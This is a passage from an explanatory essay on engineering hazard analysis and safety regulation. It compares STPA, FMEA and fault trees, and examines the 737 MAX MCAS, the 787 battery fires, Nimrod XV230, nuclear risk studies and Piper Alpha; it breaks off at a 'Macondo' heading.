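With one person per method, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. If Beer had done the STPA and Sulaman the FMEA, each might still have found many of the same hazards. The paper also cites an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre (2007) that compared FMEA with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how people might use a system wrongly. FMEA was better for finding failures inside the system, and misuse cases were better for finding failures in how users interact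 with it. People seem to find the kinds of problems their method focuses on, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

### Second analyses of the same system

Many comparisons favourable to STPA start from an existing analysis. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's creators or people involved in its development carried out much of this work.

ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, uses a wheel brake system to illustrate its methods, which include fault trees and FMEA. Leveson and four colleagues analysed the same system with STPA in 2014. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's team reported that STPA identified hazards the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

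Leveson's team knew what the other analysis contained because it was the published example in ARP 4761. That example was written to teach the method, not by a rival team trying to find as many hazards as possible. It had to be short, so some of its gaps may be simplifications. The comparison is better evidence that the example draws attention away from software and pilots than that engineers who follow ARP 4761 on a real aircraft would miss the same hazards.

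A joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station. The agency had already analysed the spacecraft with fault trees. Teikari reports that STPA found every cause in the fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, where radar rules would otherwise prevent it. They identified 19 safety requirements that neither official analysis included.

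In both cases, the new analysis found things the old one had missed, but a second analysis with the old method might have done so too. The two hospital teams used the same method on the same process and still listed mostly different failures. To show that STPA made the difference, researchers would need to have a fresh team repeat the fault tree analysis, then compare what it added with what STPA added.

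An analysis that finds more problems doesn't always make a system safer. In a 2012 master's thesis, Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear power plant in Canada that engineers had earlier analysed with FMEA. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the FMEA had, but Teikari notes that none of them was particularly significant.

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reached a similar result at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. He analyzed a system that pumps water into the spent fuel pool if the normal cooling fails. The plant's existing risk model of the system was based on an FMEA, which listed 40 failure modes across 27 components, and a separate study of human error, which identified four operator errors. Koivisto carried out the STPA himself, and it covered all 40 failure modes and the four operator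 errors.

STPA gave a fuller picture of the human errors. The existing model assigns a single probability to the operator not recognising that the system is needed or failing to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios describe how an operator might go wrong, such as by following the wrong instructions and connecting the pump to an empty tank. In another, the operator does everything correctly, but the pump breaks because there is air in the pipe and nobody can reach the valve that would let it out during a severe accident.

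Even so, Koivisto concludes that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took. He thinks FMEA is probably better for single-component failures, which a probabilistic model needs. The experts he spoke to found the control diagram most useful, because it combines information from many documents in a form that people from different fields can discuss.

This judgement carries some weight, since authors who try a new method usually have a reason to report that it was worthwhile. But the system was a poor test of what STPA is supposed to do best, because it has no automated control and people open the valves and start the pump by hand. The finding that STPA covered every known failure is weaker than it sounds, because the risk model already existed and Koivisto, in his account of the analysis, mentions no precaution against knowing its contents.

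### A blind test in the nuclear industry

A better test would use a real event that the analysts don't know about. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for electricity companies, came close to this when it compared several methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, on a real nuclear plant design. The analysts didn't know that a plant of that design had had an accident. According to the account Teikari cites, only STPA produced a scenario for the accident.

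This design avoids the main weakness of the other comparisons. The analysts couldn't steer towards the right answer, and the answer was an event that had really happened, not an entry on somebody else's list. However, it was a single event. If every method had a 30 per cent chance of finding it, there would still be a fair chance that just one of them did. With five equally good methods, that chance is

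5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.36.

The winner could then have been any of the five. Teikari's source is also an introduction to STPA by Leveson and her colleagues, who had a strong reason to mention this result and less reason to describe what the other methods found that STPA didn't.

Other research sponsored by EPRI concluded that no single method could deal with the hazards of digital control systems, according to *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019). STPA was good at finding new kinds of digital failure, while fault trees were good at showing which combinations of failures matter. Sandia, where Williams and Clark work, responded by developing a method that combines the two. Engineers insert the unsafe commands found by STPA into a fault tree.

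They tried the combined method on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that stop the supply. The combined tree had 256, of which 100 consisted entirely of unsafe commands, with no hardware failure.

Just 20 new causes could account for all 220 new combinations, because the system fails only if both steam generators lose their water, and each cause for one generator can pair with every cause for the other. If each generator has six possible hardware causes, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. If STPA adds ten unsafe commands for each generator, there are 16 × 16 = 256, which is the published total. Of these, 10 × 10 = 100 involve only commands, which also matches the published figure.

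Those entries may be important, but a reader who sees only the totals might think the combined method is seven times as good at finding hazards. Stirrup makes a related complaint about comparisons that rely on the number of causes found. Williams and Clark's more practical result was that eight of the 18 digital components didn't contribute to the loss of water, so the plant could spend its limited security budget on the other ten.

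### Explaining old accidents with new methods

Researchers often promote a method by showing that it could have prevented a famous accident. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) describes this as an early stage in a method's typical history, often carried out by the method's inventors. Companies then try the method without measuring the results and call it a success. Reviewers later call it successful because so many companies use it and so many papers mention it.

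Hindsight makes it too easy to show that a method would have found the hazard behind a past accident. Anyone who has read about the rental cars that shut down on the ferries can draw a control diagram that includes a ferry and ask what happens if the car moves while its engine is off. The method will then appear to reveal the hazard. Before the accident, the analyst would have had to choose ferries from among all the places a car might be. A fair test would also count the predicted hazards that never mattered, but papers about a single accident rarely include these.

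Rae and colleagues accept that a worked example can still show how much effort a method takes and whether the method can describe a certain hazard in principle. A method that can't represent the ferry hazard even in hindsight won't find it in advance. But this is only a minimum requirement, and several competing methods may meet it equally well.

Rae and colleagues also object to how researchers use the term "case study". They reserve it for studies that observe practitioners doing work they would have done anyway. If researchers apply a method themselves to an example they have chosen, Rae and colleagues call it a worked example, however realistic the system. By this definition, the collision avoidance and Loviisa studies are both worked examples, although they are presented as case studies. The distinction matters because researchers can choose a system that suits the method and take as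 long as they need, while an engineer on a real project may have incomplete drawings, a deadline, and a manager who hopes the system will be found safe.

They say that the accident theory behind STPA has hardly changed since 2004, despite many papers applying it, and that nobody has found a case where it and a rival theory make different predictions that researchers could test. They also say that twenty years of research on safety cases produced notations and guidance but almost no studies of whether safety cases make systems safer. They believe the field has no empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety to any other.

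That last claim is probably too strong for finding hazards. The Stuttgart experiment, the hospital studies and the collision avoidance study are small, but they support the modest conclusion that different teams and methods find substantially different hazards. Rae and colleagues also acknowledge that their paper is a personal manifesto, not a systematic review, and decline to cite examples of the typical career because there are too many. They include themselves among the researchers responsible for the problem.

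Their remedy is to watch how engineers work before inventing more methods. They mention thousands of theses proposing new hazard analysis methods, most of which no company will ever use. For the braking system, a researcher might sit in on a carmaker's HAZOP meetings and record who first mentions the vehicle behind, what prompted the remark, and whether anyone writes it down.

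## What accident investigations show: the 737 MAX, the 787 battery and Nimrod XV230

Accident investigators can read the hazard analysis that engineers wrote before the accident, and sometimes their emails. Three well-documented cases are the Boeing 737 MAX, the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787 and the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230. In each, it matters whether anyone recognised the feature as new, whether the analysts identified the hazard, how they rated it, and where the process failed.

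### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

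The larger engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. MCAS countered the nose-up push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

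Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and for manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

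Boeing had used MCAS before, on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. The version on the 737 MAX had none of these protections.

### A hazard that Boeing named and underrated

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS. Boeing considered "uncommanded MCAS" activation, even to the full limit of its movement, and rated it "major" for normal flight. That rating is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard may reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload, but it should not bring the aircraft down.

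Because the rating was "major", the design could rely on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled that out, because FAA guidance doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the column and re-trim the aircraft. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes cutting off electric power to the trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

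Boeing also had pilots try the hazard in a simulator, but the engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed, either on the two accident flights or on an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault and landed safely. On the earlier flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening.

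After the crashes, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explain the timing. FAA test guidance often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

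4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees.

Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct the stabilizer movement that MCAS would make in four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, however, MCAS would reach its 2.5-degree limit in about 9.3 seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice that movement. The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. They did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

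Boeing had its own evidence from a simulator session in 2012, when one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found this result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 but found no sign that anyone had passed it on to the FAA. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they hadn't known about the result. The session involved a tight turn rather than an ordinary climb after take-off, so it didn't reproduce the accidents, but it should still have made Boeing doubt that every pilot would react in four seconds.

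Boeing also assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would fully re-trim the aircraft after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few.

For manoeuvres outside normal flight, Boeing rated a false activation "hazardous", which meant that its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing counted the small chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre at all:

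1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

MCAS itself could therefore be a thousand times less reliable than the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

### Why the certification process didn't catch it

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the changed-product rule, a manufacturer has to reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed this rule. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the reassessment because they were unchanged and MCAS didn't affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended that manufacturers also examine anything that can affect a change.

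Another gap came from analysing only the worst case. Before MCAS existed, Boeing had rated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other as catastrophic, the highest rating. Because the rating couldn't go any higher, Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that MCAS had made a simpler failure, a false reading from one sensor, far more dangerous.

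Boeing also did not revise its safety assessment document when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had assessed the version that worked only at high speed and decided that high speed was the critical case. The reviewers had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record a finished design rather than to shape it.

People inside Boeing disagreed about how new MCAS was, or at least how to describe it. Boeing's engineers told the reviewers they hadn't considered it novel, partly because the tanker already had it. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained notes of a 2013 meeting at which employees worried that emphasising a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS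 and had called it new.

The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, its records of open certification questions, on the 737 MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA would probably have written one if its technical staff had known the details, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not been written to cover. The paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

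That is plausible, but it depends on somebody having time to investigate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while the Boeing unit that did certification work for the FAA had about 1,500 people. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to that unit.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS behave incorrectly. By June 2016, Boeing had identified both the hazard and its cause. When the issue came up again at a meeting that month, participants decided that other systems would react to the failure and that MCAS needed no redesign.

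### Was the 737 MAX compliant?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice within five months, the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and much of it is an argument for stronger oversight, but they had good evidence that the FAA considered the aircraft compliant. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no "noncompliances".

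The FAA may have judged the 737 MAX's compliance too generously. Its rules required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew receives and the action the crew has to take, and Boeing's assessment left out several of those warnings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also could not establish that the aircraft met every requirement the review examined. If the aircraft did not comply, the problem was partly that nobody enforced the rules, and better rules alone would not have solved it.

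The 737 MAX case doesn't simply favour either a risk-based or a compliance-based process. Boeing identified the hazard in its analysis, but rated its severity using pilot reaction times from official guidance. The rules then allowed a single sensor because the rating was low. The SMIRK team made a similar assumption when it relied on an attentive driver to make up for a missed pedestrian.

### What US certification rules have changed

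Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety review of a critical new design feature. Congress also told the FAA to work with other countries on the changed-product rule.

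In August 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on system safety assessments, which now explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Advisers from industry and government had proposed an update 23 years earlier, in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry.

The ban on single failures would not have been enough to stop MCAS, because it applies only to conditions rated catastrophic. The duty to check assumptions about pilots addresses the mistake more directly. That duty will help if the FAA has enough specialists to do the checking, but the reviewers found very few experts in human behaviour on its certification staff.

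### The 787 battery

The FAA did recognise the 787's large lithium-ion batteries as a new feature. Such batteries can overheat and catch fire. The special condition the FAA wrote for them in 2007 required the design to prevent, among other things, any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at the airport in Boston. Nine days later, a battery in an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody died, but regulators grounded all 787s.

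Boeing had analysed the 787 battery and predicted that a cell would release smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. It considered overcharging the only known way to start a fire, so it added protection against overcharging. To see what a short circuit inside a cell would do, engineers drove a nail into one. The cell gave off smoke but did not burn, and the damage did not spread to neighbouring cells.

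When the second battery failed, the 787s in service had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures was at most

100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01.

The airlines had two failures. If the prediction had been correct and the failures independent, the chance of two or more would have been about 0.01² / 2, or one in 20,000. This is enough to reject the predicted rate, though two failures are too few to establish the true rate.

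Confirming the prediction in advance would have taken about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which wasn't practical, so Boeing had to rely on assumptions about how cells fail. In its final report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US safety board traced the fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which overheated and made the neighbouring cells overheat too. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that a short circuit would affect only that cell and wouldn't cause a fire. It neither discussed this assumption openly nor justified it, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA didn't notice the omission.

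As with MCAS, the engineers knew about the initial failure but underestimated what would follow. The special condition stated the right goal, but the FAA did not require a test in which one cell of an installed battery overheats until it fails. Such a test could have shown whether the cell's failure would spread, without anyone having to predict its cause. If someone had known enough to ask for it, this fixed test would have been a useful check on the hazard analysis.

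Boeing later added insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke out of the aircraft. These protections work whatever causes a cell to fail. In January 2014, a cell failed in another Japan Airlines 787, and the damage did not spread to the rest of the battery.

The safety board also recommended in 2014 that manufacturers discuss and justify their key assumptions early in the certification of designs that need special conditions. The recommendation would not have covered MCAS, which had no special condition, even if the FAA had adopted it immediately.

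### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that had been in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an additional cooling system to it in about 1979, and made the in-flight refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Each change made a fire more likely. None of this was new technology by 2006, and the hazard came from the combination of a hot duct and escaping fuel.

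Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. This gave them a chance to examine the whole aircraft. Nobody had that chance with the 737 MAX, because Boeing certified it one change at a time. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

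The Nimrod's hazard log listed the hazard as H73. But BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had shown them to be under control, and about 30 per cent "unclassified". H73 was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The Ministry's team later dealt with the remaining hazards inadequately.

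He traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case had therefore become a paperwork exercise where people tried to document the aircraft's safety instead of looking for reasons to doubt it. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, and he thought this should have been a warning.

The Nimrod safety case was nominally risk-based, but the participants treated it as a document they had to deliver, which is how people often describe compliance at its worst. Hopkins pointed out in his defence of safety cases that no outside regulator reviewed it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people responsible for the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

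### What case reports can and can't show

Engineers had at least partly foreseen each of these hazards. Boeing had listed uncommanded MCAS activation and tested a short-circuited battery cell, and the Nimrod's hot duct was in the hazard log. The cases are therefore better evidence about how engineers misjudge or neglect known hazards than about which process finds unknown ones. They show that a hazard can appear in an analysis and still not be under control, but they can't show how often this happens.

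Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate the chance of several outcomes. Those he had told how the war ended rated that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows that a sensor brought down two aircraft can't easily read an old email about that sensor as its recipient did. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. Those records probably contain many worried questions about problems that never hurt anyone, but the committee had little reason to mention them in a report on two crashes.

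Investigators also start with disasters. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, yet most of those models have never had an accident like the 737 MAX crashes. We can't tell from the crashes alone whether the assumptions were reasonable for simpler failures, other safeguards made up for them, or the necessary combination of faults hasn't occurred yet.

Hazards that engineers catch are largely missing from the public record. If someone at another manufacturer questioned a design's reliance on a single sensor and the company added a second, there was no accident to investigate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that US airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years under the certification process it was criticising. That record suggests that the process, together with pilots, mechanics and long experience, stopped many other problems, though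 it doesn't excuse the treatment of MCAS.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to re-examine every US-certified airliner whose safety assessment relies on pilots responding immediately and correctly. If published, the results could provide some of the missing evidence by showing how often that assumption was wrong in aircraft that have not crashed.

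## Industries that changed approach: nuclear power and offshore oil

Nuclear power and offshore oil both relied heavily on prescriptive rules before regulators gave risk analysis a larger role. The nuclear record is especially useful because engineers published a major risk study in 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so knowledge of the accident could not have influenced the study.

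### The accidents a reactor had to withstand

In design-basis licensing, the regulator prescribes the accidents a plant must withstand, and the applicant calculates whether it would. For American reactors in the 1970s, the best-known prescribed accident was a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The applicant had to assume that a safety component would fail at the same time (the single-failure criterion), but didn't have to estimate how likely the break was.

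A small leak in a nuclear plant develops differently from a large one. The pressure can stay high for a long time, and the operators have time to help or make things worse. Even so, many engineers expected a plant that could survive the largest leak to survive smaller ones too.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) also considered how likely accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it for the US government. His team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They began with events such as a leak and drew event trees, which branch wherever a safety system could work or fail. They then used fault trees to estimate the probability of each failure.

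The method can change which accident looks most important. Suppose a large break happens once in 10,000 years and a small leak once in 1,000, and that after either, emergency cooling fails one time in 100. Small leaks would then melt the core once in 100,000 years and large breaks once in a million, so a regulator who concentrates on large breaks would be working on the smaller risk.

Rasmussen's team also ranked small leaks and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, such as a loss of feedwater) above a large pipe break as causes of a core melt. They found that human error contributed a good deal, for instance when somebody left a valve closed after maintenance. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

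Critics soon disputed the study's risk estimates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not determine whether the estimated risk was too high or too low.

Failures with a shared cause were one difficulty. Where they lacked data, Rasmussen's analysts sometimes took the geometric mean of two limits. For two valves that each fail one time in 10,000, these are the chance of a joint failure if the valves are independent and the chance if they always fail together:

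√(1/100,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 1/1,000,000.

This figure is a compromise between two assumptions, not a measurement, and the true value could be a hundred times higher or lower. In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Lewis's group had also complained that the NRC paid too little attention to transients, small leaks and human error, even though the study had shown that they mattered.

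### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The water level was high in one part of the system, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

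The accident began as a transient that turned into a small leak, and the operators made it worse. This fit Rasmussen's ranking of risks much better than the regulator's emphasis on large breaks. However, the accident cast some doubt on his estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 years in total, so the expected number of core melts was about 400/20,000 = 0.02. One accident gives some reason to think the estimate was too low, but it can't settle the question.

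The study's success was also not very specific, because "small leaks, transients and human error" covers a great many accidents, much as the SMIRK team's "missed pedestrian" covers many postures. Neither of the two plants it examined came from the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island plant, where a loss of feedwater was more likely to open the relief valve. Risk analysts at the time also mostly counted steps that operators might leave out, and gave much less thought to operators switching off working equipment because they had misunderstood what was happening.

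The incident record contained a warning too. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer. The operators there had also cut back the cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time. A regulator that quickly turned incidents into rules could have required better instructions before 1979 without a risk study.

Decker reports that the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island blamed the regulatory system for creating "rule-following automatons". The inquiry also found that operators' training put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. This is evidence against relying heavily on rules, but operators with equally poor training could have made the same error under a risk-based regime.

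### What the risk studies left out before Fukushima

The NRC used risk studies more after the accident and turned some of their results into fixed requirements. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger. In 1988 the NRC required plants to show they could cope with such a blackout for a set time, usually four or eight hours.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the site, which lost all but one of its 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. The blackout at the damaged reactors lasted more than a week.

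Japanese risk studies had dealt mainly with equipment failures and mistakes inside a single reactor. They had not properly covered tsunamis or several reactors losing power together. Seawater can disable nearly all of a site's generators within minutes, so the studies omitted a single cause of many simultaneous failures.

The prescriptive side failed too, because it required the plant to withstand a tsunami of only 5.7 metres. Engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had identified the hazard in 2008, when they calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked for further study, and by 2011 neither the design requirement nor the plant's defences had changed.

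Together, the accidents suggest that a regulator can use a risk study to correct its priorities among the events the study includes, but that the study doesn't help with events its analysts left out.

### The new US rule for reactors

American nuclear rules developed around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. Many new designs use other coolants, such as molten salt or gas, so they can't have a large break in a water pipe. The NRC therefore adopted 10 CFR Part 53, which can apply to any reactor technology. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers can still use the older licensing routes instead.

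The eCFR text requires applicants to use probabilistic risk assessment (the approach Rasmussen's team pioneered), another systematic evaluation, or both. They look for sequences of failures, human errors and outside events that could release radioactive material. The results help them choose which accidents to design for and decide which equipment matters most. They must update the assessment at least every five years.

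Other parts of the rule are fixed. In the accidents chosen as the design basis, a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two hours. The eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* requires the applicant to analyse these accidents with conservative, non-probabilistic methods. The applicant may count only on safety-related equipment and certain human actions. For other accidents, the rule sets no numerical risk limit and leaves the NRC to decide which objectives are acceptable.

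The NRC's new rule, Part 53, drops the single-failure criterion. *Part 53*, the NRC's summary of the rule, explains that the criterion ignored how much a component contributes to risk, and that a broader evaluation can replace it. The FAA moved the other way in 2024, when it revised its rules to explicitly ban single failures that cause a catastrophe. The NRC's approach saves effort on unimportant components, but it makes safety depend more on how complete the analysis is.

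Part 53 partly compensates for this by requiring defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. The layers must allow for gaps in knowledge and in the applicant's models. Except for design-basis accidents, the safety analysis may not rely entirely on a single feature, however robust. A second barrier can stop a release that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't help anyone find the hazard, and a single unforeseen event could destroy both barriers.

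For very small reactors, the NRC has proposed relying less on identifying every possible accident. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, in The National Law Review, describes the proposal, which would limit a reactor to ten metric tons of nuclear material. An applicant could assume a severe hypothetical accident and show that the dose at the site boundary stays within 1 rem. If the assumed accident is worse than any that could happen, the applicant doesn't need to know what might cause it.

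The framework is still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 553 pages of amendments that would also affect Part 53, and its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors.

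When applicants do more analysis, the regulator also has more to check. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency had lost its most experienced people. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Hopkins's argument that goal-based regulation needs expert reviewers applies here, especially to designs with no operating history.

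### From Robens to Piper Alpha

*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces the history of the three regimes Britain's offshore industry has had. At first, the minister simply told companies to follow an industry code. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 people died. The inquiry warned that generalisations about such a complex industry could be "inapt and dangerous", but still recommended a detailed legal code.

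Parliament passed the necessary law in 1971, but regulators took until 1980 to complete 11 sets of regulations. The rules on controlling wells came last, although large platforms had been producing oil since 1975.

Meanwhile, a committee under Lord Robens, which had examined workplace safety on land, reported in 1972 that there was too much safety law and that this made people see safety as the government's job. Parliament responded in 1974 with general duties for employers and a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Offshore, officials applied parts of the new law alongside the old detailed rules. From 1977, a body within the department that issued drilling licences enforced both.

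On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform used equipment that was still under maintenance, after the permit system and communication between shifts had broken down. Gas escaped and exploded, and this first explosion knocked out emergency systems. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fires. The disaster killed 167 men.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought prescriptive rules encouraged a compliance mentality and dealt badly with interactions between components. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case, and that responsibility for regulation move to the HSE. Under regulations from 1992, operators had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduce the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and they could not operate until the HSE had accepted their safety case. Wilkinson points out that Cullen recommended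 keeping fixed rules alongside safety cases.

Piper Alpha is weak evidence that rules miss novel hazards. The danger of a gas explosion was well known, and the permit system existed to prevent such accidents, but staff often ignored it. Cullen also found the regulator's inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The fires fed by the other platforms are better evidence for his point about interactions, because inspecting one platform's equipment wouldn't necessarily have revealed how the three would affect one another.

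Besides the safety case, Britain got a new offshore regulator, and managers who had seen what could happen gave safety more attention. In 1989, before Cullen reported, Britain also ordered operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to pipelines, a prescriptive rule. If platforms became safer, each of these changes may have contributed.

Successive resubmissions of safety cases under the new regime seemed to bring diminishing returns, so in 2005 the government replaced resubmission every three years with a thorough review every five. The HSE then inspected about 100 installations and reported in 2007 that maintenance varied widely and that some pipes and valves were deteriorating. Companies also poorly understood how worn equipment could affect safety systems in a major accident. Paterson still prefers safety cases, partly because he thinks no regulator could write detailed rules for an industry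 this complex. But a safety case describes a platform with working equipment, so it becomes less accurate as the equipment wears out.

### Macondo

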